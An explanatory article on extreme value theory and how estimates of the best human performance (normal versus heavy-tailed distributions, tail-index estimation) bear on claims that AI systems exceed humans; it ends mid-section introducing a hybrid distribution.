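# Extreme-value estimates of the best human output and their use in comparing people with AI

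## The question and the ideas it needs

Extreme-value estimates are calculations of how good the best of many people, or the best of many pieces of work, is likely to be. They are based on facts about the whole group, such as its average and how widely its members differ. The calculations use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set. Risk managers use the theory to judge worst cases, and researchers on innovation use it to study what makes the best of many product ideas good. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to ask whether an AI system has passed the best human at some task, how far above people a "superintelligent" system would be, and whether one strong system could match many people together.

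People use "better than humans" to mean at least three things: better than a typical person, better than the best person, or better than everyone together.

### A typical person, the best person, everyone together

Suppose that five people and an AI system each sit the same test of ten hard problems. The scores below are invented.

| | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
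| Carla | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 |
| Dev | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 5 |
| Ewa | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| The AI system | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| At least one of the five people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |

Carla has the middle score of the five, and the AI is well above her. It also beats Ewa, the best of them, by one problem. Yet the five people between them solved eight problems, because Carla alone among them cracked problem 7 and Dev alone cracked problem 8. The AI is therefore better than the typical person, better than the best person, and worse than the group. An earlier version of it with a score of 5 would have passed Carla and lost to Ewa. (Pooling the solved problems is only one way to add up many people's work, and other ways give other totals.)

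Published definitions of advanced AI differ along the same lines. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a system about as versatile as a person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a series of levels. According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), these start with systems at least as good as 50 per cent of skilled adults, rise to 90 and then 99 per cent, and end with "superhuman" systems that outperform every human.

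*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places AGI at roughly the level of the median human and sets a far higher bar for "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), which has to beat large groups of experts on virtually every task. For example, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would do so perhaps ten times faster. The report limits the experts' time and technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and have it solve the problem. A footnote defines the group's performance as the best it could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". On tasks where working in a group doesn't help, an ASI therefore has to beat the best single person.

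The distance between the bars can greatly affect a forecast. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or the next at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). The remarks NDTV quotes include no task or scale for checking either date.

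Chess programs are clearly better than any individual human. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the vagueness of claims that AI is superhuman, gives ratings of about 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the strongest human and 3700 for the best programs. The comparison is less clear in radiology. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its study. Since fewer than 1 per cent of people are radiologists, it could be described as better than 99 per cent of humans or better than about three-quarters of radiologists. Four radiologists are also far too few to estimate how good the world's best radiologist is.

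Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers tend to compare their models with whichever people are easy to recruit, and then reduce those people's results to an average. They cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70 per cent and leading models had reached 85 to 88 per cent. These models outscore the average expert, but whether they outscore the best one depends on how much experts' scores vary, which an average doesn't show.

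### Ability, output and the spread of scores

An output is one scored product of a person or system, such as an idea, a proof, a test result or a game. Ability is the level around which a person's scores vary over many tries. Researchers can score outputs, but they have to infer ability from those scores. The best output in a population might not come from the most able person.

A distribution describes which scores occur in a group and how often. Its mean is the average score, which is 4 for the five people in the example. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The five people's scores lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points from the mean, so the squared distances average 2 and the SD is about 1.4. The AI's score of 7 is 3 points above the human mean, or 2.1 SDs.

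Someone at the 90th percentile has done better than about 90 per cent of the group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose using percentiles to compare AI systems with people. They would give the same tasks to a system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. They discuss systems that score above the median, or at the 99th percentile, on all ten. They note that a stronger test would require the system to match the highest score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of what people can do.

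Percentiles also have a ceiling. The AI in the example beats all five people with its score of 7, so a score of 10 would not raise its percentile. Claiming that a system is far above the best human, rather than just above, requires a unit of distance, which is why so many of these arguments use SDs.

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare best (or worst) values lie. Statisticians treat each new output as a random draw from the distribution. Draws are independent if knowing one result doesn't help predict another. The maximum of N draws is the highest value among them. It varies by chance from one set of N draws to the next, so an estimate usually gives the expected maximum, which is the average over many such sets. The expected maximum rises with N, but slowly if the distribution is normal (bell-shaped).

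### Where the average matters and where the best does

Suppose two teams each produce a hundred outputs, scored out of 100. Every output of the steady team scores 60. The erratic team produces ninety-nine that score 10 and one that scores 95, for a mean just under 11. If the outputs are processed invoices, the steady team is much better, because each invoice counts and somebody has to redo the bad ones. The erratic team is better if the outputs are designs for a new product, because the company will build only one design and that team has the best one.

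Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, draw the same contrast between innovation and manufacturing. A firm seeking an innovation would usually prefer one outstanding idea and ninety-nine bad ones to a hundred that are merely good, whereas most manufacturers would prefer a hundred sound units to one superb unit and ninety-nine that must be scrapped. Mathematical proofs are like ideas in this respect, since one correct proof settles a theorem however many attempts failed before it. Drug discovery is a mixed case, because one compound that works can justify a whole programme, but the company still pays for the trials of those that don't.

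An AI system's average output can be better than people's even when its best output is worse. This happens when its outputs vary less in quality, so that it seldom produces anything terrible or remarkable. Which comparison matters depends on the work.

For the best output to be useful, somebody must also recognise it. Girotra and colleagues name four influences on the quality of the idea that a group ends up with: how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell good ones from bad. A group with poor judgement may develop its third-best idea and drop its best. This kind of error is selection noise. An estimate of the maximum that leaves it out describes the best output the group produces, which can be much better than the one it picks.

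### Variation from try to try

The same person performs better at some times than at others. Dalal, Bhave and Fiset (2014), in *Within-Person Variability in Job Performance*, observe that researchers and managers all know this about employees, but that the variation is poorly understood and often treated as error. Treating it as error may do little harm in a study of averages, but a study of the best output then leaves out part of what produces that output.

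Two hypothetical towns have a thousand people each. In Northtown, people differ in ability, but each person produces work of the same quality every time. In Southtown, everyone has the same ability, and quality varies independently from one attempt to the next. If everyone attempts a task once, the two sets of scores can look identical, with the same mean, SD and top score. If everyone then continues until they have made a hundred attempts, Northtown's top score stays the same, but Southtown's has a 99 per cent chance of rising, because each of its 100,000 attempts is equally likely to be the highest and 99,000 of them come after the first round.

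Real populations are a mixture of the two towns. Their best output depends on how much people differ from one another, how much each person's output varies, and how many tries each person gets. A test that everyone takes once cannot separate the first two.

Some definitions of "superhuman" already allow for performance that varies from one occasion to the next. Yudkowsky's AI Alignment Forum entry *Superintelligent* calls a machine weakly superhuman if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin.

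Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system, too, can produce wildly different results when given the same task several times, especially a complex task with many steps. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the number of tries. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives an older example from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual logic puzzles. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent, against about 64 per cent for the average worker recruited online. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times before choosing an answer, at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. The scores alone don't show how much of o3's lead came from being better at solving the puzzles and how much came from the extra tries.

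### What every estimate assumes

Nobody can test everyone, so an estimate of the best human output depends on six assumptions: a scale, a mean, a spread, a tail shape, a count, and independence. Any claim about an AI that uses such an estimate depends on them too.

The scale comes first because the other ideas have no meaning without it. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that no general measure of performance makes sense across all possible minds, although people talk about superhuman and animal intelligence as if both had a place on one rough spectrum. Even among humans, the size of a gap depends on what one measures. By AI Impacts' figures, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile. The choice of units matters too, so a claim that a system is "five SDs above humans" depends on the scale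 as well as the system. If the examiner in the invented test squares every score, to give more credit to people who get into the harder problems, the ranking stays the same but the AI moves from 2.1 SDs above the human mean to 2.7.

The mean and the spread come from a sample, so the result depends on who was in it. Graduate students in physics will have a higher mean on a physics test than the general public and will probably differ less among themselves. Scoring errors also affect the result. Careless judges give different marks to work of equal quality, which widens the measured spread and raises the estimate of the maximum even though nobody's work has improved.

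The next idea is the shape of the tail, where data are scarcest and the answer depends on them most. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to these methods for forecasters, points out that the maximum of a large number of draws very likely comes from the tail, so a curve that fits ordinary values well can still forecast the extreme badly. Its example is human height, which follows the normal curve only up to two or three SDs from the mean. A forecaster who trusts the curve beyond that point will underestimate the height of the tallest person in the world and overestimate that of the shortest. Height is about as easy to measure as any human trait, and the tail is far harder to check for research ability or the quality of ideas.

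The count is the number of draws. It could be the eight billion people alive, the few thousand trained to attempt the task, or the total number of attempts those few thousand make over their careers. These numbers differ by orders of magnitude, and the one chosen must refer to the same population as the mean and SD. If the mean and SD come from professional radiologists, for example, the count should not include everyone alive.

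Finally, the simple formulas treat the draws as independent. Girotra and colleagues explicitly state this as a condition of their model. But people who trained in the same departments and read the same papers tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same ones, and copies of one AI model have even more in common. The effective number of tries is the number of independent draws that these overlapping outputs are equivalent to. For a thousand researchers who start from the same three papers, it may be far below a thousand.

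## The expected maximum when ability is normally distributed

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the statistician Francis Galton used the normal curve to estimate how rare great ability is. He sorted men by natural ability into grades of equal width and calculated how many belonged in each. Out of every million men, he put 256,791 in the grade just above average, 233 in grade F (1 in 4,300), 14 in grade G (1 in 79,000) and one in X, which covered everything above G. His counts imply that each grade is about 0.7 SD wide and that X begins about 4.9 SD above the mean, which is very close to the modern estimate for the best of a million people.

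A preface to *Hereditary Genius* explains that mathematicians devised the normal curve to describe errors of measurement in astronomy and surveying, and that the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet extended it to the proportions of the human body. Galton extended it to the mind, and his figure of a single man in grade X depends on that hypothesis. He had no test of ability to check his numbers against, though he insisted that they rested on "no uncertain hypothesis".

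The British statistician Leonard Tippett published tables of extreme values in 1925. According to Harter (1961), one gave the probability that the largest value in a normal sample stays below a given level, for samples of up to 1,000. Another gave the average distance between the smallest and largest values, for samples of 2 to 100. The expected maximum lies half that distance above the mean, because the normal curve is symmetrical.

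### Deriving the maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that one random draw is x or lower. The largest of N draws is x or lower only if all N of them are. If the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)^N

About 97.7 per cent of a normally distributed population scores less than 2 SD above the mean. The chance that all of a random hundred people score below that level is 0.977^100, or about 10 per cent. So a group of a hundred will usually include somebody above 2 SD, although only about one person in 44 scores that high.

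This formula works for any distribution. Differentiating it gives the density of the maximum, N · F(x)^(N−1) · f(x), where f is the density of a single draw. One draw lands at x, the other N−1 fall below it, and any of the N could be the one at the top. The expected maximum is the average of x weighted by this density:

Expected maximum = ∫ x · N · F(x)^(N−1) · f(x) dx

The integral runs over all possible scores and has no simple general solution for the normal curve, so people compute it numerically or approximate it.

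The expected maximum of N draws only has to be calculated once for each N, using a normal curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. For any other normal curve, the expected maximum is that result multiplied by the SD, plus the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to these methods, gives the example of five draws from a population with a mean of 10 and an SD of 2. The expected maximum of five standard draws is 1.163, so the best of the five should average 10 + 2 × 1.163, or about 12.33.

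### Approximations and how far they miss

The best-known approximation is √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is an upper limit, and *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* (Su Jianlin, 苏剑林, 2025) gives a short proof. In the proof, M is the maximum, E[M] is its average, and t is any positive number.

1. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Therefore exp(t · E[M]) is at most the average of exp(tM).
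2. The largest of N positive numbers is never more than their sum. The average of exp(tM) is therefore at most N times the average of exp(tX) for a single draw X, which is exp(t²/2) for a standard normal curve.
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), and its value there is also √(2 ln N).

The limit is somewhat too high at any realistic N. Su simulated 10,000 samples of 4,096 draws each and found an average maximum of 3.63, compared with 4.08 from the formula. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematical paper on random graphs, includes a correction that it credits to Harald Cramér. The correction is to subtract (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln N), where γ is about 0.577. For eight billion draws, this lowers the estimate by 0.33, from 6.75 to 6.42. The correction shrinks very slowly as N grows.

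Gunnar Blom's 1958 approximation is much closer. It estimates the expected maximum of N draws as the score that a fraction (N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25) of the population falls below. EnvStats' *Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution*, the manual page for a statistics package, compares Blom's result for ten draws, 1.547, with the accurate figure of 1.539. Blom's fraction is an adjustment of N/(N + 1), the average position of the highest of N random points between 0 and 1. Without the adjustment, the estimate for ten draws is 1.34. This is too low because the normal curve stretches out the top percentiles, so the average score of the highest draw is above the score at its average percentile.

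The table gives all values in SDs above the mean.

| Number of draws (N) | Expected maximum | √(2 ln N) | Overshoot of √(2 ln N) | Blom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.53 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.48 | 3.23 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 | 0.39 | 4.85 |
| 8 billion | 6.41 | 6.75 | 0.34 | 6.40 |

The arithmetic is reliable even for the largest populations. An algorithm that Royston (1982) published for samples of up to 2,000 gives an expected maximum of 6.447 for ten billion draws, and two simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* agree with it to within 0.001. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) propose a shortcut, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4, where N is the number of draws, from two to 100 million. It gives 4.87 for a million draws.

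### An IQ of 196

IQ scales conventionally have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. If intelligence follows a normal curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people should have an IQ of about 100 + 15 × 6.41, or 196. The cruder formula gives 201.

The actual maximum could easily be a few points higher or lower, because 196 is an average. The maximum of many normal draws roughly follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. Simulations in *Extreme Value Theory 3*, with between 100 and 100,000 draws, match the average this curve predicts. For eight billion draws, the curve's SD is about 0.2 of the population's SD, or 3 IQ points.

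No test could confirm the figure of 196, because test publishers assign IQs by comparing people with a reference sample. In a sample of 5,000 people, which would be large, the best should be about 3.7 SD above the mean, at an IQ of about 155. The publisher would have no data on anyone between 155 and 196, and so no evidence of how rare such people are or which questions they could answer. Even a test hard enough to separate them would only rank them. To give the top scorer an IQ of 196, the publisher would have to know that this person was the best of eight billion and then read the number off the normal curve, so the score could not be evidence that ability follows that curve.

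### Changing the assumptions

The estimate for any normal population is the mean plus the SD multiplied by the expected maximum from the table. This makes it easy to see how much each assumption matters. For eight billion people:

| Change | Effect on the expected best |
|---|---|
| Mean rises by 1 SD | +1 SD |
| Spread widens by 10 per cent | +0.64 SD |
| Population grows tenfold | +0.34 SD |
| Population doubles | +0.10 SD |

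Getting the population wrong by a factor of ten changes the estimate about as much as using √(2 ln N) instead of the accurate figure. Errors in the SD matter far more, because raising it by 10 per cent has the same effect as increasing the population about eightyfold. A 10 per cent error is easy to make. If judges score work with random errors whose SD is a little under half that of the real differences in quality, the measured SD will be 10 per cent too large. An error of 1 SD in the mean matters even more, since it has the same effect as making the population more than a thousand times larger.

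*Anyone for chess?* (2026), a statistician's note on the ratings of top players, uses the heights of Dutch and Norwegian people to illustrate how little population size affects the expected maximum. If both countries have the same mean and SD, the tallest Dutch person shouldn't be much taller than the tallest Norwegian, even with three times as many Dutch people. With populations of a few million, the expected difference is about 0.2 SD, or about 1.4 cm if the SD of height is 7 cm.

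A similar argument applies to talent that never had a chance to develop. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* examines the claim that undiscovered athletes throughout history could fill a whole professional league with players better than the best real player. It assumes that about 120 billion people have ever lived and that only a billion of them had a real opportunity to play professional sport. The best of a billion should be about 6.1 SD above the mean, and the best of 120 billion about 6.8 SD. In simulations, an average of about 77 people in the larger population exceeded 6.1 SD, which is enough for several teams but far fewer than the thousands the claim requires. The calculation assumes that people without opportunities had the same distribution of talent as the others.

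The draws also have to be independent. *Anyone for chess?* considers groups whose members all have "something in common", so that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. Because a shared influence moves everyone up or down together, the expected maximum's distance from the mean is multiplied by √(1 − ρ) if the total variance stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of eight billion would average 4.5 SD above the mean instead of 6.4. This correction would be wrong if the SD came from comparing the members with one another, because that SD already excludes whatever they share. The upper limit √(2 ln N) still holds for correlated normal draws, since the proof above doesn't use independence.

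All of these figures assume that ability is normally distributed. If the distribution had a heavier tail, the best person would be further from the mean, and adding people would raise the maximum by more.

### When the better average loses

Suppose an AI system's outputs on some task are on average 1 human SD better than people's but vary half as much. If human outputs have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the AI's have a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.5. Both sets of outputs are normally distributed and independent, and people and the AI get the same number of tries.

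| Tries on each side | Best human output | Best AI output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.62 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 3.43 |

On average, the AI's best output is better than the best human output for up to 27 tries, although by then the gap is tiny. From 28 tries onwards, the best human output is better. Each extra try adds twice as much to the expected human maximum as to the AI's, because human outputs vary twice as much, and this eventually outweighs the AI's lead of 1 SD in average output.

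The crossover comes where the expected maximum from the first table equals the AI's lead divided by (1 − k), where k is the AI's spread as a fraction of the human spread. With a lead of 1 SD and k = 0.5, that is 1 / 0.5 = 2, which the expected maximum reaches between 27 and 28 tries. The crossover is extremely sensitive to both the lead and k. If the lead is 2 SD instead of 1, it moves from about 27 tries to about 18,000. If the lead stays at 1 SD but k is 0.8, it moves to about two million. At k = 0.9 it is around 7 × 10^22, which is more tries than people will ever make.

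With a few hundred outputs from each side, it would be hard to tell 80 per cent from 90 per cent. The same data could therefore suggest that people's best ideas overtake the AI's after two million tries or that they never do. The AI's higher average is much easier to establish.

An AI system can also make more tries than people do. In the original example, it would need about 470 tries to match the best of 100 human outputs, and about 160,000 to match the best of 1,000. These figures assume that the tries are independent, but repeated outputs from one AI model seldom are.

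### Standard deviations are not amounts

An estimate of 6.4 SD describes how rare the best person is under a normal curve. It does not by itself measure how much more that person can do. In *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum thread about how long AI might take to pass from ordinary to outstanding human ability, one participant uses the estimate to argue that human intelligence covers a narrow range. The participant reasons that intelligence is roughly normal, so the best person alive is 6.4 SD above average, "which is essentially a little over 2x", and concludes that differences of orders of magnitude between people are impossible.

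When asked about the method, the participant explained that they multiplied the number of SDs by 15, added 100, and divided the total by 100. By this method, someone 4 SD above average is 1.6 times as intelligent as the average person, and someone 6.4 SD above average is 1.96 times as intelligent.

IQ has no true zero, so the ratio of two scores isn't meaningful. One runner can be twice as fast as another because a speed of zero means standing still, but an IQ of zero doesn't mean an absence of intelligence. The mean of 100 and SD of 15 are conventions. With a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the best person would score 1,141, or 2.3 times the average. With a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, the ratio would be 2.9. The person's ability and rarity are the same on every scale. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio changes when they are converted to 68°F and 50°F.

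The method also gives absurd results at the bottom of the scale. By symmetry, the lowest IQ among eight billion people should be about 4, which would make the most intelligent person roughly fifty times as intelligent as the least. In a population ten times larger, the lowest IQ would be below zero and the ratio negative.

Another participant in the thread cites better evidence for a narrow human range. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities such as running, and often found a ratio of about two or three. These ratios are meaningful because the abilities have a real zero, but they apply only to the abilities he measured. AI Impacts looks instead at tasks that people care about, and finds that the human range there seems large compared with the range of performance below it.

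Chess ratings, like IQ scores, have no true zero, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A gap of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds. The strongest human's rating of 2837 is 1,337 points above the 1500 of an average serious player, so the stronger player should score about 2,200 game points for every one the weaker player scores. The ratio of their ratings is only 1.9, which doesn't measure that advantage. Nobody has a similar way to convert differences in IQ or SDs of general ability into results, so an estimate that an AI is 8 SD above the human mean can't be used to calculate how much more work it could do than the best person, at 6.4 SD.

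## How the shape of the tail changes the estimate

The estimate that the best of eight billion people would be 6.4 SD above the mean assumes a normal curve. Other curves can fit the same facts about ordinary and very good people but put the best person much higher.

### The same two facts, three different answers

Suppose a scale measures how much useful research people produce. The median person scores 1, and one person in a thousand scores above 3.7. The 3.7 figure comes from forecasts about AI researchers. At least three familiar distributions fit both values.

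If scores are normal, the mean is also 1. The 99.9th percentile of a normal curve lies 3.09 SD above the mean, so the SD must be 2.7 / 3.09, or 0.874.

If scores are lognormal, their logarithms are normal. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 3.7 is 1.308, so the logarithms have an SD of 1.308 / 3.09, or 0.423.

If scores above the median follow a Pareto tail, the share of people who score above x is 0.5 × x^(−α), where a larger α means a thinner tail. If one person in a thousand scores above 3.7, then 3.7^α = 500, so α is about 4.75.

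Only one person in eight billion is more than 6.33 SD above the mean of a normal curve. (The expected maximum, 6.41, is slightly higher because a maximum varies further upwards than downwards.) The score that one person in eight billion exceeds is therefore:

- Normal: 1 + 0.874 × 6.33, or about 6.5
- Lognormal: exp(0.423 × 6.33), or about 15
- Pareto: (0.5 × 8 billion)^(1/4.75), or about 105

| Share of people who score higher | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto upper half |
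|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.2 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 6.5 | 15 | 105 |

An AI system that scored 20 would produce three times as much as the best person if scores were normal, and about a third more if they were lognormal. With the Pareto tail, about 2,600 people would outscore it.

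### The three limit forms

F(x)^N is the chance that all N draws are x or lower. As N grows, it falls to zero for every x below the top of the distribution, which shows that the maximum keeps rising but not how it varies. To see the pattern in that variation, statisticians subtract one number from the maximum and divide the result by another, choosing new values of both for each N.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies to the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution settles into a fixed one with some spread as the number of draws grows, that fixed distribution has one of three forms: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published the result in 1928, and the mathematician Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943. *Extreme value statistics and some applications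 in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) compares it to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many draws tend to follow a normal curve.

The condition fails, for example, when each person tosses a coin until it comes up heads. As the number of people grows, the largest number of tosses never converges to a fixed distribution, because no rescaling removes the jumps between whole numbers.

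The Gumbel form is exp(−e^(−y)), where y is the rescaled maximum. It arises when the tail has no upper limit but thins out faster than any power of x. The easiest case to derive is the exponential distribution, in which the share of draws above x is e^(−x). On average, one draw in N exceeds ln N. The chance that all N draws stay below ln N + z is (1 − e^(−z)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−z)) as N grows. In this case, y is simply the maximum minus ln N.

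Normal and lognormal distributions also lead to the Gumbel form, but their maxima grow at different rates. The largest of N normal values grows roughly as √(2 ln N). The largest lognormal value is the exponential of the largest normal one, so it grows roughly as exp(c√(ln N)), where c depends on the spread of the logarithms.

Pareto tails lead to the Fréchet form, exp(−y^(−α)) for positive y. The maximum grows as N^(1/α), so a larger population multiplies it instead of adding to it. Chance also has a larger effect on the maximum. In nine out of ten populations of eight billion, the best person would score between 6.4 and 6.9 if scores were normal, but between about 83 and 196 with the Pareto tail.

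The Weibull form applies to distributions with a ceiling. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) explains that it arises when the density near the ceiling follows a power of the distance to it. The gap between the maximum and the ceiling then shrinks as a power of the sample size N.

The next table adds two distributions to the example, one with an exponential upper half and one with a ceiling at 5. All five have a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7.

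| Upper tail | Limit form | Growth of the maximum | Score exceeded by 1 in 8 billion | By 1 in 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 5 | Weibull | Towards 5 | 4.93 | 4.95 |
| Normal | Gumbel | √(2 ln N) | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Exponential | Gumbel | ln N | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Lognormal | Gumbel | exp(c√(ln N)) | 14.6 | 16.9 |
| Pareto | Fréchet | N^(1/α) | 105 | 171 |

Three of these distributions share the Gumbel limit form, but their estimates for the best person range from 6.5 to 14.6, so the limit form alone does not determine the estimate. The tail's shape also depends on the scale. Taking the logarithm of every score turns the lognormal distribution into a normal one and the Pareto tail into an exponential one. A claim that ability has a heavy tail therefore needs a scale on which differences are meaningful, such as the amount of useful research a person produces.

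### What a thousand scores can rule out

The median and the 99.9th percentile aren't enough to choose between the three original curves, but accurate scores for a thousand people could be, because the curves differ well below the top. About 100 of the thousand should score above 2.12 if scores are normal, 38 if they are lognormal and 14 if the upper half is Pareto. The normal curve also puts about one person in eight below zero, which makes no sense for an amount of research.

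But a sample of a thousand people would usually include only about one who scored above 3.7, so it would contain almost no information about the region where one curve reaches 6.5 and another reaches 105.

A tail's shape is also hard to identify from the tail alone. On a chart of the share of people above each score, with logarithmic scales on both axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line with a slope of −α. A lognormal tail bends downwards, but slowly. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) describes it as superficially like a Pareto distribution whose exponent gradually rises. In the example, the lognormal curve's exponent is about 8 at a score of 3.7 and about 15 at the score of the best of eight billion. Over a short range of scores, the changing exponent is easy to mistake for a constant.

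Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 from a Pareto, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on such a chart, and their statistical test could not rule out a Pareto tail for any of them. Larger samples help. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) reports simulations in which a method for telling Pareto from lognormal data had an error rate of around 4 per cent with 1,000 observations. But in those simulations the whole sample followed one distribution or the other. Clauset and colleagues point out that when only the tail might be Pareto, only the values above the start of the tail count. If the tail is the top 5 per cent, a sample of 1,000 people has only 50 such values.

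A heavy tail can also be an artefact of pooling. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), a study of how far people travel, a statistical test rejected a Pareto tail for 53 per cent of individual travellers, but for only 17 per cent of samples of the same size that mixed travellers together. Similarly, if people with different abilities each produce research whose quality has a fairly thin tail, the combined data may still look Pareto.

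### Estimating a tail from data

The usual way to study a tail is to set a high threshold, discard everything below it, and fit a curve to the rest. Under broad conditions, values far enough up any tail approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. Among people who score above the threshold u, the share who exceed it by more than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto-like with α = 1/ξ (the Fréchet form). If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail (the Gumbel form). If ξ is negative, the tail has a ceiling at u + σ/|ξ| (the Weibull form). The Pareto tail in the example has ξ = 0.21.

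The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too high, few values remain and chance has a large effect, but if it is too low, ordinary values distort the estimate of the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures and apply several to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua. One method put ξ at 0.29, while two others, which modelled ordinary rainfall as well as the extremes, gave 0.08 and 0.16. The corresponding values of α range from about 3.4 to 12.5. Rainfall measurements are fairly accurate, and few datasets on research ability are as large as this one.

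When the tail is known to be Pareto, the Hill estimator estimates ξ by dividing each score above the threshold by the threshold and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Its standard error is about ξ/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. In the example, the 50 best of a thousand people score above 1.62, so k = 50. With ξ = 0.21, the standard error is about 0.03.

The extrapolated estimate is the threshold multiplied by r^ξ, where r is the share of people above the threshold divided by the much smaller share of interest. For one person in eight billion, r is 0.05 divided by 1/(8 billion), or 400 million. Because ξ is the exponent of a large number, a small error in ξ changes the estimate greatly.

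| Share of people who score higher | Estimated score | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.0 | 4.2 to 8.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 16 | 8.4 to 30 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 105 | 33 to 330 |

The top of the range is about twice the bottom at one in 10,000, and ten times the bottom at one in eight billion. The uncertainty starts to grow well before such extremes. *Estimation and uncertainty quantification for extreme quantile regions* (2019) simulates 1,500 observations from a very heavy-tailed distribution. On a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent interval is 5.1 units wide for the value that one observation in 750 exceeds, and 6.8 units wide for the value that one in 3,000 exceeds.

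The ranges in the table assume that the tail is Pareto. Without that assumption, the tail's shape must also be estimated from the 50 scores, which raises the standard error of ξ to about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.17, and gives a 95 per cent range for ξ of about −0.13 to 0.55. A tail with ξ = −0.13 has a maximum possible score, while one with ξ = 0.55 is so heavy that its SD is infinite. More data would narrow the range only slowly. In simulations from *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011), eight tests correctly distinguished a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.20 from an exponential one only 57 to 76 per cent of the time with 200 tail values. Getting that many values at the same 5 per cent threshold would take a sample of 4,000 people.

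### A normal centre with a Pareto tail

Human height departs from the normal curve a few standard deviations from the mean, and research output might too. A hybrid distribution allows for this by following one curve up to a chosen point and another beyond it.

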